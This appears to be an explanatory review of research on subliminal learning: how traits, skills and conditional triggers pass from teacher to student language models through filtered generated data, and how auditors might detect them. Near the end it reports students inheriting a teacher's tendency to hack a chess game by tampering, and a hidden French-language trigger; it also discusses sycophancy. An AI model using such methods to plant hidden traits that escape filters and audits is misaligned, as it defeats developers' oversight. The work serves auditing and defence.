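# How behavioural traits pass between AI models through generated training data, and what naming the teacher and judge tells an auditor

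## How models are trained on the output of other models

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers train by adjusting them until the model produces the continuations they want. The first and longest stage of training uses mostly text written by people, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and code. Developers then train the model on a much smaller set of examples to turn it into an assistant that answers questions. In recently published pipelines, other models write nearly all of these examples. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) counts it among the most widely used techniques in language model development.

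The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. A judge is a model that filters, ranks or scores training data, and a rollout is one complete answer from a model. Developers want the student to learn the teacher's skill, but it may also pick up a trait, which is a measurable behavioural tendency such as a preference for one animal, a verbal habit or a readiness to blackmail someone in a staged test. Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a trait even from data with no visible connection to it, and named this effect subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats their procedure on models whose weights anyone can download.

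### One prompt through one pipeline

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the data and code behind every stage of its Olmo models, so an outsider can follow a single prompt from start to finish. Some prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) sent such prompts to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which wrote out a chain of reasoning and an answer. For mathematics and code, they mostly used QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen series.

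The team then removed answers that broke off or repeated themselves, answers that mentioned other developers, and answers with too many Chinese characters or with "Chinese political values" in the reasoning. The last rule suggests that people who build these pipelines already expect some of a teacher's habits to carry over, and try to catch the ones they can describe. QwQ-32B wrote up to sixteen answers to each Python problem, and the team kept those that passed tests written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

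About 2.3 million examples remained and were used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT shows the student a prompt and a fixed answer, and adjusts the weights so that each successive token of the answer (a word or part of one) becomes slightly more probable. Normally only the answer counts towards the error, so the student learns to reproduce any patterns in the answers, wanted or not, but does not learn to write prompts.

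SFT can be done in two ways. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and, for each large matrix of them, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the frozen one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a LoRA of rank 32 trains about 262,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Researchers without a large company's computers like LoRA for its low cost. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) paid about $30 to train a student of nine billion weights on some 20,000 answers. The result of any LoRA experiment might differ under full fine-tuning.

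Preference optimisation follows SFT and trains the student on prompts that each come with two answers, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the usual method, adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. It measures each answer's change in probability against a frozen copy of the student from the start of this stage, which discourages the student from drifting far from the copy to widen the gap between the two answers.

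Ettinger and colleagues built the preference pairs for Olmo's reasoning model without a judge. They paired an answer from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model from the same family about fifty times smaller, and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. The contrast between the answers mattered more than the text of either. In tests on a development version of the student, further SFT on the Qwen3 32B answers alone lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on both sets of answers raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. The same teacher's answers can evidently have different effects depending on how training uses them, which suggests that knowing which model wrote the data may not be enough to tell what the student learned from it.

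In the last stage the student writes its own training material. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, has the student answer one prompt several times, scores each answer, and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the best answer has an advantage of +0.3 and training makes it more probable. The worst has an advantage of −0.3 and becomes less probable, while the middle two have an advantage of zero and contribute nothing to the update. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of scores within the group, but the Olmo team left that step out. A simple rule can score answers to a mathematics problem, but an open-ended chat question has no answer to check against, so Qwen3 32B read each attempt and gave it a score between 0 and 1.

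By the end of all this, five models from three other developers had had a hand in one student.

### Four jobs, and how much each lets through

Another model can write a student model's training data, filter it, rank answers against one another, or score them one at a time. These roles differ greatly in how much of that model's behaviour they can pass to the student.

A model that writes training data passes on whole texts. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even a list of numbers can carry hundreds of bits per example, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. An essay or a chain of reasoning has plenty of room for information nobody asked for.

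A filter affects the student only by determining which examples stay in the training data, which doesn't include the filter's ratings. It cannot add text that the teacher never wrote, but strict filtering can still change the character of a dataset. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a strict filter used for a pair of Japanese-English models. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rated each generated answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and the developers kept only answers with full marks on all five. Together with two simpler filters, this cut one set of 50,000 mathematics prompts to between 27,000 and 36,000 examples, depending on how much reasoning the developers had asked the teacher to do.

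Ranking yields one bit per pair. In *Human or Synthetic* (2026), a model writes two candidate replies, Qwen3 32B votes on them 32 times in shuffled order, and the majority winner is labelled "chosen". The 32 votes together determine only which reply gets that label. The LLM-jp developers had their judge score four answers by the student, then paired the best with the worst. There are twelve ways to pick a best and a worst from four, so each selection is worth about three and a half bits. Even so, the labels carry little information. The smaller LLM-jp-4 model trained on 154,561 pairs, and at one bit each those labels total about 19 kilobytes, roughly the size of a short essay.

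A judge can also pass on a trait. A preference for one animal out of a dozen takes fewer than four bits to specify, so 19 kilobytes is ample if the judge's choices happen to correlate with that preference. Judges already routinely pass on a preference for length. The chat version of Olmo 3 was trained partly on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, and Ettinger and colleagues report that such judges tend to favour longer answers and that students trained on their choices often become long-winded. The team therefore discarded chat pairs whose two answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This filter works because length is easy to measure, but developers cannot write a similar rule for a bias they have not noticed.

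When a judge model scores a student model's answers, the student receives only one number per answer. In the experiments of *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a small Llama model wrote eight answers to each prompt and gpt-oss-120b scored them against a written rubric. The student saw no comments or corrections from the judge. Kim and Choi (2026) stress in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that, under GRPO, the judge can influence the student only through how it ranks the student's own attempts. Scoring every answer more generously has no effect, because adding 0.1 to all the scores in a group also raises the average by 0.1 and leaves every advantage unchanged.

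In on-policy distillation, a popular method, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote. *Motif 3* (2026) uses one number per token, while *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary, more than 100,000 tokens, at every position. The method falls between having the teacher write the training text and having it score the student's answers, because the student trains on none of the teacher's text but receives far more information than a single score.

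Pipelines also divide these jobs among models differently. For LLM-jp-4, gpt-oss-120b wrote most of the SFT answers, filtered them, and later judged the student's attempts, so any quirk it has could have entered at all three stages. NVIDIA used several models for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). GLM-5 wrote several candidate answers for the chat data and NVIDIA's own Nemotron-GenRM picked the best, while DeepSeek models answered the mathematics problems. For DeepSeek-V4, the model being trained also acts as its own judge on tasks that are hard to verify.

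### Same base model, same family, no relation

Pretraining starts from random weights and produces a base model, which developers train further to make assistants, specialists and judges. An initialisation is the set of weights from which any stretch of training begins. Pretraining begins from random weights, and fine-tuning begins from the base model or a later checkpoint. The initialisations of a teacher and a student can be related in three ways, and much of the evidence depends on which one applies.

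The models may share a base model, in which case their weights started out identical and then diverged. This is common in industry. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), frontier developers increasingly train several specialists from one checkpoint and then merge their skills into a single model. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) gives an example with five specialists, all derived from one Qwen vision-language model. Because the specialists' weights correspond position by position, the developers could average them directly before using the specialists as teachers.

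Models in the same family share a developer and a name, and probably much of their data and training method, but not their weights. Qwen3 32B, for example, has fifty times as many weights as Qwen3 0.6B. An outsider can't infer a shared initialisation from similar version numbers either. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, the teacher is Gemini 3.1 Pro and the student is trained from the base model of Gemini 3 Flash, and the two have different initialisations.

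Unrelated models come from different developers and different pretraining runs, as when Conmy used Google's Gemma to teach a Qwen base model. An unrelated student may still have trained on its teacher's text, because base models have usually been trained on a good deal of other models' output before anyone fine-tunes them. Before SFT, the LLM-jp developers continued pretraining on a mixture that included a corpus of about 87 billion tokens. gpt-oss-120b had rewritten the synthetic part of that corpus. The whole SFT mixture held 5.4 billion tokens. A list of teachers that covers only the final stages could miss the stage that used most of a teacher's text.

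### Why the teacher's name might matter

An auditor who did not build the student model can examine the finished model and may also have a statement of which models generated, filtered, ranked or scored its training data. If a trait can pass along any of the routes above, that statement might help the auditor for two quite different reasons.

One possible explanation is that traits pass between models that began from the same weights. The teacher's outputs may carry faint statistical patterns that push such a student towards the teacher but mean nothing to a reader or to most other models. If traits travel this way, knowing the teacher's name helps an auditor only if the student's is also known. The same dataset could be harmless to one student and not to another, and reading it would not reveal the difference. Replacing the teacher with a model from a different base should stop the transfer,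 even if the replacement has the same trait.

The other reason is the teacher's habits. A model that readily slips into role-play, or responds despondently when users correct it, may show faint traces of this across thousands of ordinary answers. Any competent student can imitate that way of writing, so it hardly matters whether the student is related to the teacher. An auditor would want to know how the teacher behaves, and its name identifies a model they can test. Switching to a better-behaved teacher should help a lot, even if it comes from the student's own family, while an unrelated teacher with the same habit should help very little.

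These predictions conflict, so experiments can distinguish between them. Google DeepMind treats subliminal learning as one of several hypotheses for why traits survive filtering, and counts transfer between models with different initialisations as evidence against it. Conmy chose an unrelated student for the same reason, judging that this "mostly" rules out subliminal learning. The distinction also applies to judges, since a judge may share the student's base model or have preferences that any student would learn to satisfy. Both explanations could be true for different traits or different routes, in which case an auditor would need to know the models' ancestry as well as their names.

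## A preference passed through number sequences between copies of one model

A list of numbers has no tone or phrasing for a student model to imitate. If a student trained on such lists ends up with its teacher's favourite animal, the obvious candidate explanation is the weights the two models share. Cloud and colleagues designed an experiment of this kind, and in June 2026 two groups published repeats of it using models that anyone can download. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) sought to explain the effect in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) also reproduced it, and concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it is fragile.

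### The experiment

Both groups worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about seven billion weights. To make a teacher, they gave the model a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then gave it a dull task, typically continuing a short list of three-digit numbers.

Blank and colleagues discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000. They also had a second model search the lists for numbers associated with cats, such as 9 for nine lives, or 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in a standard character code. They then used SFT to train the student, an unmodified copy of Qwen, on the remaining lists without the cat prompt. Finally, they asked it 50 questions, such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word", and sampled many answers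 to each.

In Blank and colleagues' version, the original Qwen model named cats in 2.0% of its answers, while students named them in 67.7%, averaged over six runs. Nief and colleagues measured a rise from 9.5% to 39.0% with somewhat different training settings. Training on numbers alone does not have this effect. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), control students trained on number lists from a teacher with no special preference did not acquire one.

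The size of the effect varies widely from run to run. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained several Qwen students for each of five animals. The owl students named owls 30.7% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points, while the tiger students named tigers 16.1% of the time, with a standard deviation of 25.9 points. Nief and colleagues traced most of this variation to the particular batch of lists the teacher produced, and little to randomness in training. One failed attempt at transfer is therefore weak evidence that a teacher is harmless.

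### Where the signal sits

The cat prompt slightly changes the odds of each number the teacher writes. Liu and colleagues measure this with the "preference gap", which is the log probability of a list under the cat prompt minus its average log probability under several neutral prompts. A list that is 20% more probable with the cat prompt has a gap of ln 1.2, or about 0.18. Some lists have negative gaps, but the average over the teacher's own lists cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever the prompt changes the teacher's output at all. A set of 10,000 lists can therefore favour the cat prompt on average even if no single list looks unusual.

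The teacher's preference affects the number sequences mainly at a few positions. At most positions, a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would write the same next token. The tokens where they would differ are called divergence tokens. Nief and colleagues report that in earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, leaving these positions out of the student's training stopped the preference from passing to the student.

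An earlier theory was that particular numbers are tied to particular animals inside the model, so that making "087" more probable also makes "owl" more probable. Such ties exist, but they cannot fully explain transfer, since Schrodi and colleagues found that it still occurs when training excludes the tied numbers. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) also found that measures built on these ties predicted transfer poorly, while the overall shift in the teacher's number probabilities predicted it fairly well.

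The signal seems to depend on context more in some models than in others, and in the simplest cases much of it may lie in how often the teacher produces each number. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then took an unbiased model's lists and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts. This preserved the teacher's preference for certain numbers but removed any pattern in how one number follows another. In Pythia, a family of small research models, the new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In OLMo models about six times the size, they produced only 5% to 36%, and earlier tests of a similar kind on chat models found that almost no transfer remained.

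Divergence tokens also occur in ordinary prose, though they account for less of the transfer there. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained one copy of a model to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another copy to avoid that risk. Both teachers then answered the same science questions. About 2% of positions in the answers were divergence tokens, often plain words such as "how" and "rather". Excluding them from training narrowed the difference between the two teachers' students by 28% for one student model and 64% for another, compared with excluding the same number of random positions. Neither student model shared the teachers' base model, so the remaining difference may well pass through a more ordinary mechanism than the one in number lists.

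### A direction inside the model

Blank and colleagues propose that the student picks up a fondness for cats from number sequences by learning a steering vector. A model represents each token in a prompt internally as a long list of numbers, its activations, which each layer updates in turn. A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length that researchers add to the activations to shift the model's behaviour in a chosen direction.

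They compute one vector for the teacher and one for the student. For the teacher, they run untouched Qwen on many number requests *x*, once with the cat prompt and once with a neutral prompt, and average the difference in activations *h*:

*v*(teacher) = mean over *x* of [*h*(untouched, cat prompt, *x*) − *h*(untouched, neutral prompt, *x*)]

For the student, the prompt stays neutral both times and the weights differ:

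*v*(student) = mean over *x* of [*h*(student, neutral prompt, *x*) − *h*(untouched, neutral prompt, *x*)]

The first vector represents the cat prompt's effect on the model, and the second represents the effect of training on the numbers. Blank and colleagues compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity rose steadily over the first thousand training steps, but it stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on lists from a neutral teacher.

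That alignment could be a side effect of training with no influence on the student's answers, so the group intervened on both the teacher and the student. They first kept the cat prompt but removed the teacher vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote its lists. Students trained on those lists acquired almost no preference. When the group replaced the cat prompt with the vector, the lists did pass on the preference, so the vector is close to both necessary and sufficient on the teacher's side.

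The results for the student were less complete. Adding the student vector to the original Qwen, without any training, made it name cats much more often. Resetting a trained student's activations along that direction to their original values removed over half of the trait, but not all. Blank and colleagues accept that the vector does not fully explain the trait. They found the same broad pattern when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased text, and when they created the teacher by fine-tuning instead of prompting.

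A student learns the vector because it helps predict the teacher's numbers. When Blank and colleagues added the teacher vector to unmodified Qwen, its average error in predicting the teacher's lists fell from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about a third of the improvement from the cat prompt. Training favours any change that improves these predictions, so it pushes the student in this direction. The same direction also happens to change the model's answers to questions about animals. Students of teachers steered with random vectors learned those vectors too, though a random direction has no recognisable trait.

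The theory also predicts that if adding an animal's vector to the untouched model doesn't make it name that animal, a student that learns the vector won't name it either. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found a correlation of 0.752 between how well the vector steered the model and how often the trained student named the animal. Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and neither did training on the number lists. Peacocks were an exception at first, because the vector steered strongly but students learned the preference only when they trained for ten passes over the data instead of two.

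Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation in Pythia, but could no longer detect it after controlling for how strongly each teacher preferred its animal. A vector that steers well may therefore be mostly a sign of a strongly biased teacher. However, Zhao and Zhong compared six ways of predicting how a teacher with one trait changes a student's preference for each of the other traits in a set of thirty. Steering with the teacher's vector was the best or nearly the best predictor in all twelve settings, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81. They had subtracted each teacher's average effect, so a general difference between strong and weak teachers cannot explain their result. The interventions are still better evidence for the theory than either correlation.

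### Why other models mostly do not learn it

A cat vector makes a model write about cats and also makes some numbers slightly more likely than others. The filter removes the text about cats but leaves the shift in numbers. That shift depends on how the model's weights connect cats with digits, and there is no reason to expect the same connections in a model from a different pretraining run. The theory therefore predicts little transfer between unrelated models, as does Cloud and colleagues' gradient argument for a shared starting point.

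Blank and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen and on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, from the Allen Institute. They extracted vectors for ten traits in each model, steered each model with its own vectors, and measured whether this reduced its error on text from biased versions of both models. Steering reliably helped a model predict numbers from biased versions of itself, but steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written with that trait.

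Training full students had the same result. Qwen students of a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats 1.2% of the time, against 2.0% before training, and no other pairing of the two models produced more than a trivial rise. Belonging to the same family did not help either. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes on the lists from their seven-billion-weight Qwen teacher, and the change in cat answers ranged from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 0.7, compared with a rise of 65.7 points for the same-size copy.

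Liu and colleagues made the test easier to pass by using each student's own probabilities to pick the 10,000 most promising of 40,000 number lists. When the student and the owl-loving teacher were copies of the same model, the student named owls between 6.8% and 29.3% of the time. The figure was between 0.8% and 2.1% in all six pairings of different models among Qwen, Llama and Gemma.

Tang and colleagues found that a preference sometimes also passes between models that are not copies of each other. They trained thousands of students across many settings and counted those whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. Among Pythia students that were exact copies of the teacher's base model, 97% passed, and half of those gained more than 35 percentage points. When both the random starting weights and the order of the pretraining data differed from the teacher's,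 19% still passed, far more than expected by chance. Their median gain was only 0.8 points, although one student gained 61. When one model was Pythia and the other OLMo, 14% passed, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

Sharing a base model is thus not strictly necessary, but without it the effect is usually too small to notice. In the same experiments, some Pythia models started pretraining from identical random weights but were trained on the same data in a different order. When one of these models taught another, the median gain among successful students was 6 points instead of 35. Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on sharing the finished base model, so an auditor checking whether two models are related in this sense would need to know which checkpoint each came from.

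### How easily the effect disappears

Nief and colleagues' title calls subliminal learning a LoRA artifact, and their main evidence is how the effect changes with the adapter's rank, which sets how many parameters LoRA can train. The effect is weak at very low ranks, grows as rank increases, and then fades. Cat answers peaked at 39.0% at rank 8 and fell to 1.4% at rank 128. Eagle answers rose from 22.8% at rank 8 to 71.9% at rank 128, then fell to 6.5% at rank 512. The effect vanished under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also failed to produce it by full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo.

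Nief and colleagues suggest that a student can match the teacher's numbers either by memorising which numbers are common or by taking on the teacher's preference, which reproduces the same pattern as a by-product. A medium-sized adapter may have enough capacity to learn the preference but not to memorise the number frequencies. This is a guess, and nobody has yet explained why the preferences for cats and eagles peak at such different ranks.

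The word "artifact" now looks too strong. Tang and colleagues produced transfer by full fine-tuning in Pythia, though the model had only 160 million weights. Blank and colleagues themselves passed on some traits by full fine-tuning when they steered the teacher with a vector instead of prompting it, though more weakly than with LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) used an eight-billion-weight Qwen model that handles both text and images. In most of the students trained at LoRA ranks of 64 and 256, the change in the weights still matched the teacher's trait better than any of 29 alternatives. Blank and colleagues also found that the effect needed Adam or another method that scales each weight's update separately, but Nief and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both obtained it with plain gradient descent, although Tang and colleagues needed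 a much higher learning rate.

Nief and colleagues' other objection has held up better. The preference tends to appear only when the prompt at test time matches the one used in training. They trained wolf students under three system prompts: Qwen's default, which names the model as Qwen, a version that names it as ChatGPT, and an empty one. They then tested every student under all three. Untouched Qwen names wolves in 8.9% of its answers. At rank 32, the students named them this often:

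| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The highest figure in each column belongs to the students that trained with that prompt. In the last column, the students that trained with a different prompt scored 18.8% and 19.9%. These figures are so similar that the ChatGPT prompt itself, rather than transfer, probably raises the number of wolves. If so, the single baseline of 8.9% is too low for that column, and perhaps for the middle one.

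Nief and colleagues then switched the adapter on and off at individual tokens. Leaving it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt preserved most of the effect, while turning it off only there removed the effect. The student seems to have attached its new preference to text that was present in every training example. Matching the training and test prompts does not guarantee transfer. When Nief and colleagues used the ChatGPT prompt for both, cat and owl students showed no effect at any rank. A preference that does not appear when a student is tested under one system prompt may be obvious under another.

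### What remains unknown about commercial training

The strongest and most consistent results in Cloud and colleagues' work came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through the company's paid fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. If it uses LoRA, those results may be weak evidence about what happens when a laboratory updates every weight of its own model. If it uses full fine-tuning, the failures in open models have some other cause, either in those models or in their settings. Nief and colleagues point out that outsiders can study the effect only where they control the training.

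Laboratories also train on far more varied data than ten thousand number lists. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) think this variety could strengthen transfer, because real data may overlap in meaning with the trait, but they did not test this. The variety could just as easily dilute a faint signal from one teacher among many.

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher supplies probabilities for text the student wrote, gives more cause for concern. Tang and colleagues found that it transferred preferences more consistently than number lists did, and with less training. A few hundred distinct text samples, reused several times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did. Part of the reason is that the teacher's probabilities favoured the animal even though the text never mentioned it. Words related to the animal appeared among the ten most likely next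 tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the untouched model. Removing animal names from the calculation cut the transfer sharply, but some remained. These students trained with LoRA, so the doubt about full fine-tuning applies here too. Still, a developer that uses this method to combine several specialists from one checkpoint would have both a shared base model and a rich training signal.

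### What else has passed this way

Later work in 2026 went beyond favourite animals and found that students often acquire a relative of the teacher's trait more strongly than the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong gave teachers one of thirty preferences within a category such as colours, cities or animals, then measured how much each of the thirty answers had gained in the student. They tested five models, always with a teacher and student from the same base model. In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. With an emerald-loving teacher, for example, green gained more than emerald. After training on numbers from a vermilion-loving teacher, a student's probability of answering "red" was more than 50,000 times that of a control student, by geometric average. The probability of "vermilion" had barely changed, so a test for vermilion alone would have passed this student.

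Skills can transfer as well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in strings of words, had it answer thousands of unrelated everyday requests, and removed anything that mentioned counting or spelling. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at letter counting, while the teacher scored 95.2%. NVIDIA's Nemotron, a model from another developer, did not improve when trained on similar answers, although it learned the task well when trained on it directly.

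This result also shows a limit of the steering-vector theory. The best single vector that Dubiński and colleagues found for letter counting reached 48.8% accuracy. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training, its accuracy was zero, while the student's was 11.1%. A single direction may be enough to describe a preference such as liking cats but too simple to describe a skill. The same group also passed on a conditional habit. After training on numbers from a teacher that answered in French when a prompt mentioned a woman's name, students answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and on none of the others.

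In their most worrying case, Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to hack a chess environment that a model can win only by tampering with the game, then trained students on the teacher's number sequences. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untouched model and at most 7.3% for control students. The result rests on three students playing 64 games each, and the students learned from the teacher's probabilities rather than from the numbers alone, which made the signal stronger. Dubiński and colleagues present all their results as proof that such transfer is possible, and make no claim about how often it happens in production. Other researchers have passed traits through a judge's labels and scores, without any text from a teacher.

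Amjith and colleagues found that the effect extends from text to images. They trained 56 students on number lists alone, and in 53 of them the internal representation of unrelated pictures shifted towards the teacher's favourite thing. When they used a student to interpret prompts for an image generator, animal preferences appeared in the pictures. With one student whose teacher favoured cats, the generator drew cats 8.9 percentage points more often when the prompt asked for its favourite cute creature. Preferences for colours and art styles did not appear, apparently because the generator takes an object's colour from one word, while the student's shift is spread thinly over the whole prompt.

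They also trained students on numbers from teachers prompted to hate a topic. Students of teachers that hated owls or the colour crimson rarely named that topic as a favourite. But students of cat-hating teachers named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). These students had mostly learned the teacher's topic without its hatred of that topic. Someone who knew only that the teacher's prompt expressed hatred of cats would have predicted the wrong preference.

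## Whether a check before or after training can find a hidden trait

An auditor rarely knows in advance which trait a student might have picked up, so a useful check must work without that knowledge, either on the data before training or on the finished model. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, tested several such checks on small models. Each successful check detected only traits that reach the student by a particular route, and some traits went undetected by all of them.

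### Why shared weights draw a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues use a gradient argument to explain why a shared starting point matters, and Madl turns that argument into something measurable. Suppose a developer makes a teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the student. The teacher's displacement, Δ, is the list of changes to each weight. The developer then trains the student, still at its original weights, to match the teacher's outputs on an unrelated task.

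If Δ is small, the gap between the teacher's output and the student's is roughly *J*Δ, where *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. Gradient descent on the squared error moves each weight in proportion to the gap times that weight's influence on the output. This multiplies the gap by *J* again, with its rows and columns exchanged (*J*ᵀ). Averaging *J*ᵀ*J* over the training inputs gives a matrix *F*, so the student's first update is

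*d* ≈ *F*Δ

This update points towards the teacher if the dot product of *d* and Δ, the sum of their entry-by-entry products, is positive. The dot product equals the average squared length of *J*Δ, so it cannot be negative. To this approximation, the first update therefore moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction, but never away, whatever the data is about.

A model with two weights shows how this works. The teacher and student start with both weights at zero. A model's fondness for cats equals its second weight, and the number it writes equals twice the first weight plus the second. Fine-tuning moves the teacher's weights to (1, 2), so it writes 4 where the student writes 0. The student's first update is this gap of 4 times each weight's effect on the number, 2 and 1, which gives (8, 4) before scaling by the learning rate. The dot product of this update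 with the teacher's change, (1, 2), is 8 + 8 = 16, which is positive, so the student moves in the teacher's direction. The update raises the student's second weight, so the student becomes fonder of cats even though it trained only on a number.

An unrelated student might compute its number as twice the first weight *minus* the second. The same gap of 4 then produces an update of (8, −4), whose dot product with (1, 2) is 8 − 8 = 0. This student can match the teacher's number exactly without moving towards the teacher, and its fondness for cats falls.

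The guarantee applies to the displacement as a whole, not to each trait within it. If fine-tuning had moved the teacher to (3, −1), the teacher would output 5 and the related student's update would be (10, 5). The product would still be positive, at 25, but the student's preference for cats would increase even though the teacher's had decreased. The argument also covers only the first step, and the approximation becomes less accurate as the teacher moves further from its starting point.

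### Measuring the pull in advance

Madl calls the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's displacement "coverage". In the two-weight example it is 16 ÷ (√80 × √5), or 0.8. Calculating it doesn't require training the student, but it does require the training data, the shared starting weights and the teacher's weights. Naming the teacher is enough only if the auditor can download both the teacher and the base model. For a closed model, only the developer could do the calculation.

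Coverage works very well in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher trains on the digits alone. The student starts from the same random weights and trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. It still recognises digits well above chance.

Madl repeated this with 54 kinds of noise. Coverage and the student's accuracy had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95, where 1 means that both rank the kinds of noise in the same order. Neither the size of the first update nor how closely the student came to match the extra outputs was a useful predictor of accuracy. Madl also tested noise containing only fine detail and expected it to transfer little, but the student reached an accuracy of 0.825, close to the 0.815 that Madl's formula predicted from the noise's coverage of 0.056.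 A cosine that small can matter because the network has more than a quarter of a million weights, and two random directions among so many would have a cosine much closer to zero.

When the teacher and student started from different random weights, the calculation correctly predicted that nothing would transfer. So in this setting, an auditor with the right access could clear a dataset before anyone trained on it.

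### Preferences for a single word

Traits can also pass between language models through the last layer, which holds a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores a token by multiplying its final activations by that token's row. Related words have similar rows, so a change that raises the scores of "six", "eight" and "nine" tends to raise the score of "seven" too.

Madl fine-tuned teachers to favour one word, then trained students to match the teacher's probabilities for every token except that word. The word's probability still rose from about 0.00007 to 0.5 in Pythia, a model with 410 million weights, and to about 0.6 in a small Qwen model. Also excluding the word's 100 closest neighbours from training cut the Pythia figure from 0.49 to 0.03, while excluding 100 random words of similar frequency made no difference.

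Separate pretraining runs produce similar arrangements of words, so this route does not depend on shared weights. RedPajama, a three-billion-weight model from a different pretraining run, learned a Pythia teacher's word slightly better than a copy of the teacher's own base did (0.58 against 0.53). Madl also compared copies of the teacher's base with a sibling Pythia model from another run. The sibling's coverage was only a quarter as high, but it learned the word at least as well in all eight comparisons, so an auditor could not have relied on low coverage as a sign of safety.

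These results seem to conflict with the weak transfer between unrelated models trained on number lists, probably because the data differed. Madl's students saw the teacher's probabilities for closely related words, so their training data was more like imperfectly filtered data than a list of numbers. When Madl used number sequences to pass on a favourite digit, the digit's probability reached only about 0.017.

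A word preference is easy to find after training. Madl compared each student's token probabilities with those of placebo students, whose teachers had no trait, and flagged the token whose probability had risen most abnormally. This scan separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999 for Pythia and 0.996 for Qwen (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It works even if the word never appeared in training, because a preference for a word is a raised probability of that word. Editing the word's row so that it no longer overlapped with its neighbours then removed the preference without damaging the model.

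Deleting a name from the training data is much less effective. Student models trained on data that excluded a brand name still gave that name in every sampled answer to 28 neutral prompts, while the original model never did.

### Sycophancy and hidden triggers

Madl defines sycophancy as agreeing with a user's factual claim whether or not it is true. To separate this from a general tendency to say yes, Madl measured how much more a student's agreement rose for false claims than for true ones. The teacher and student were both copies of a one-billion-parameter Gemma model. The student trained on the teacher's probabilities for replies to factual claims, with words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" excluded.

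The student still acquired about 0.63 of the teacher's effect. Excluding the neighbours of those words as well lowered the figure only to 0.59, so transfer through vocabulary could explain very little of the effect. Madl then exchanged parts between the trained student and the original model. Combining the student's inner layers with the original output layer preserved the habit, but combining the student's output layer with the original inner layers transferred almost none of it.

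None of the checks was much use to an auditor. Coverage was slightly positive, at about 0.06, but it barely varied between datasets and did not indicate which would transfer more of the trait. The word scan flagged the student as abnormal, but no single word amounts to sycophancy, and editing the rows of the most suspicious words left the habit unchanged.

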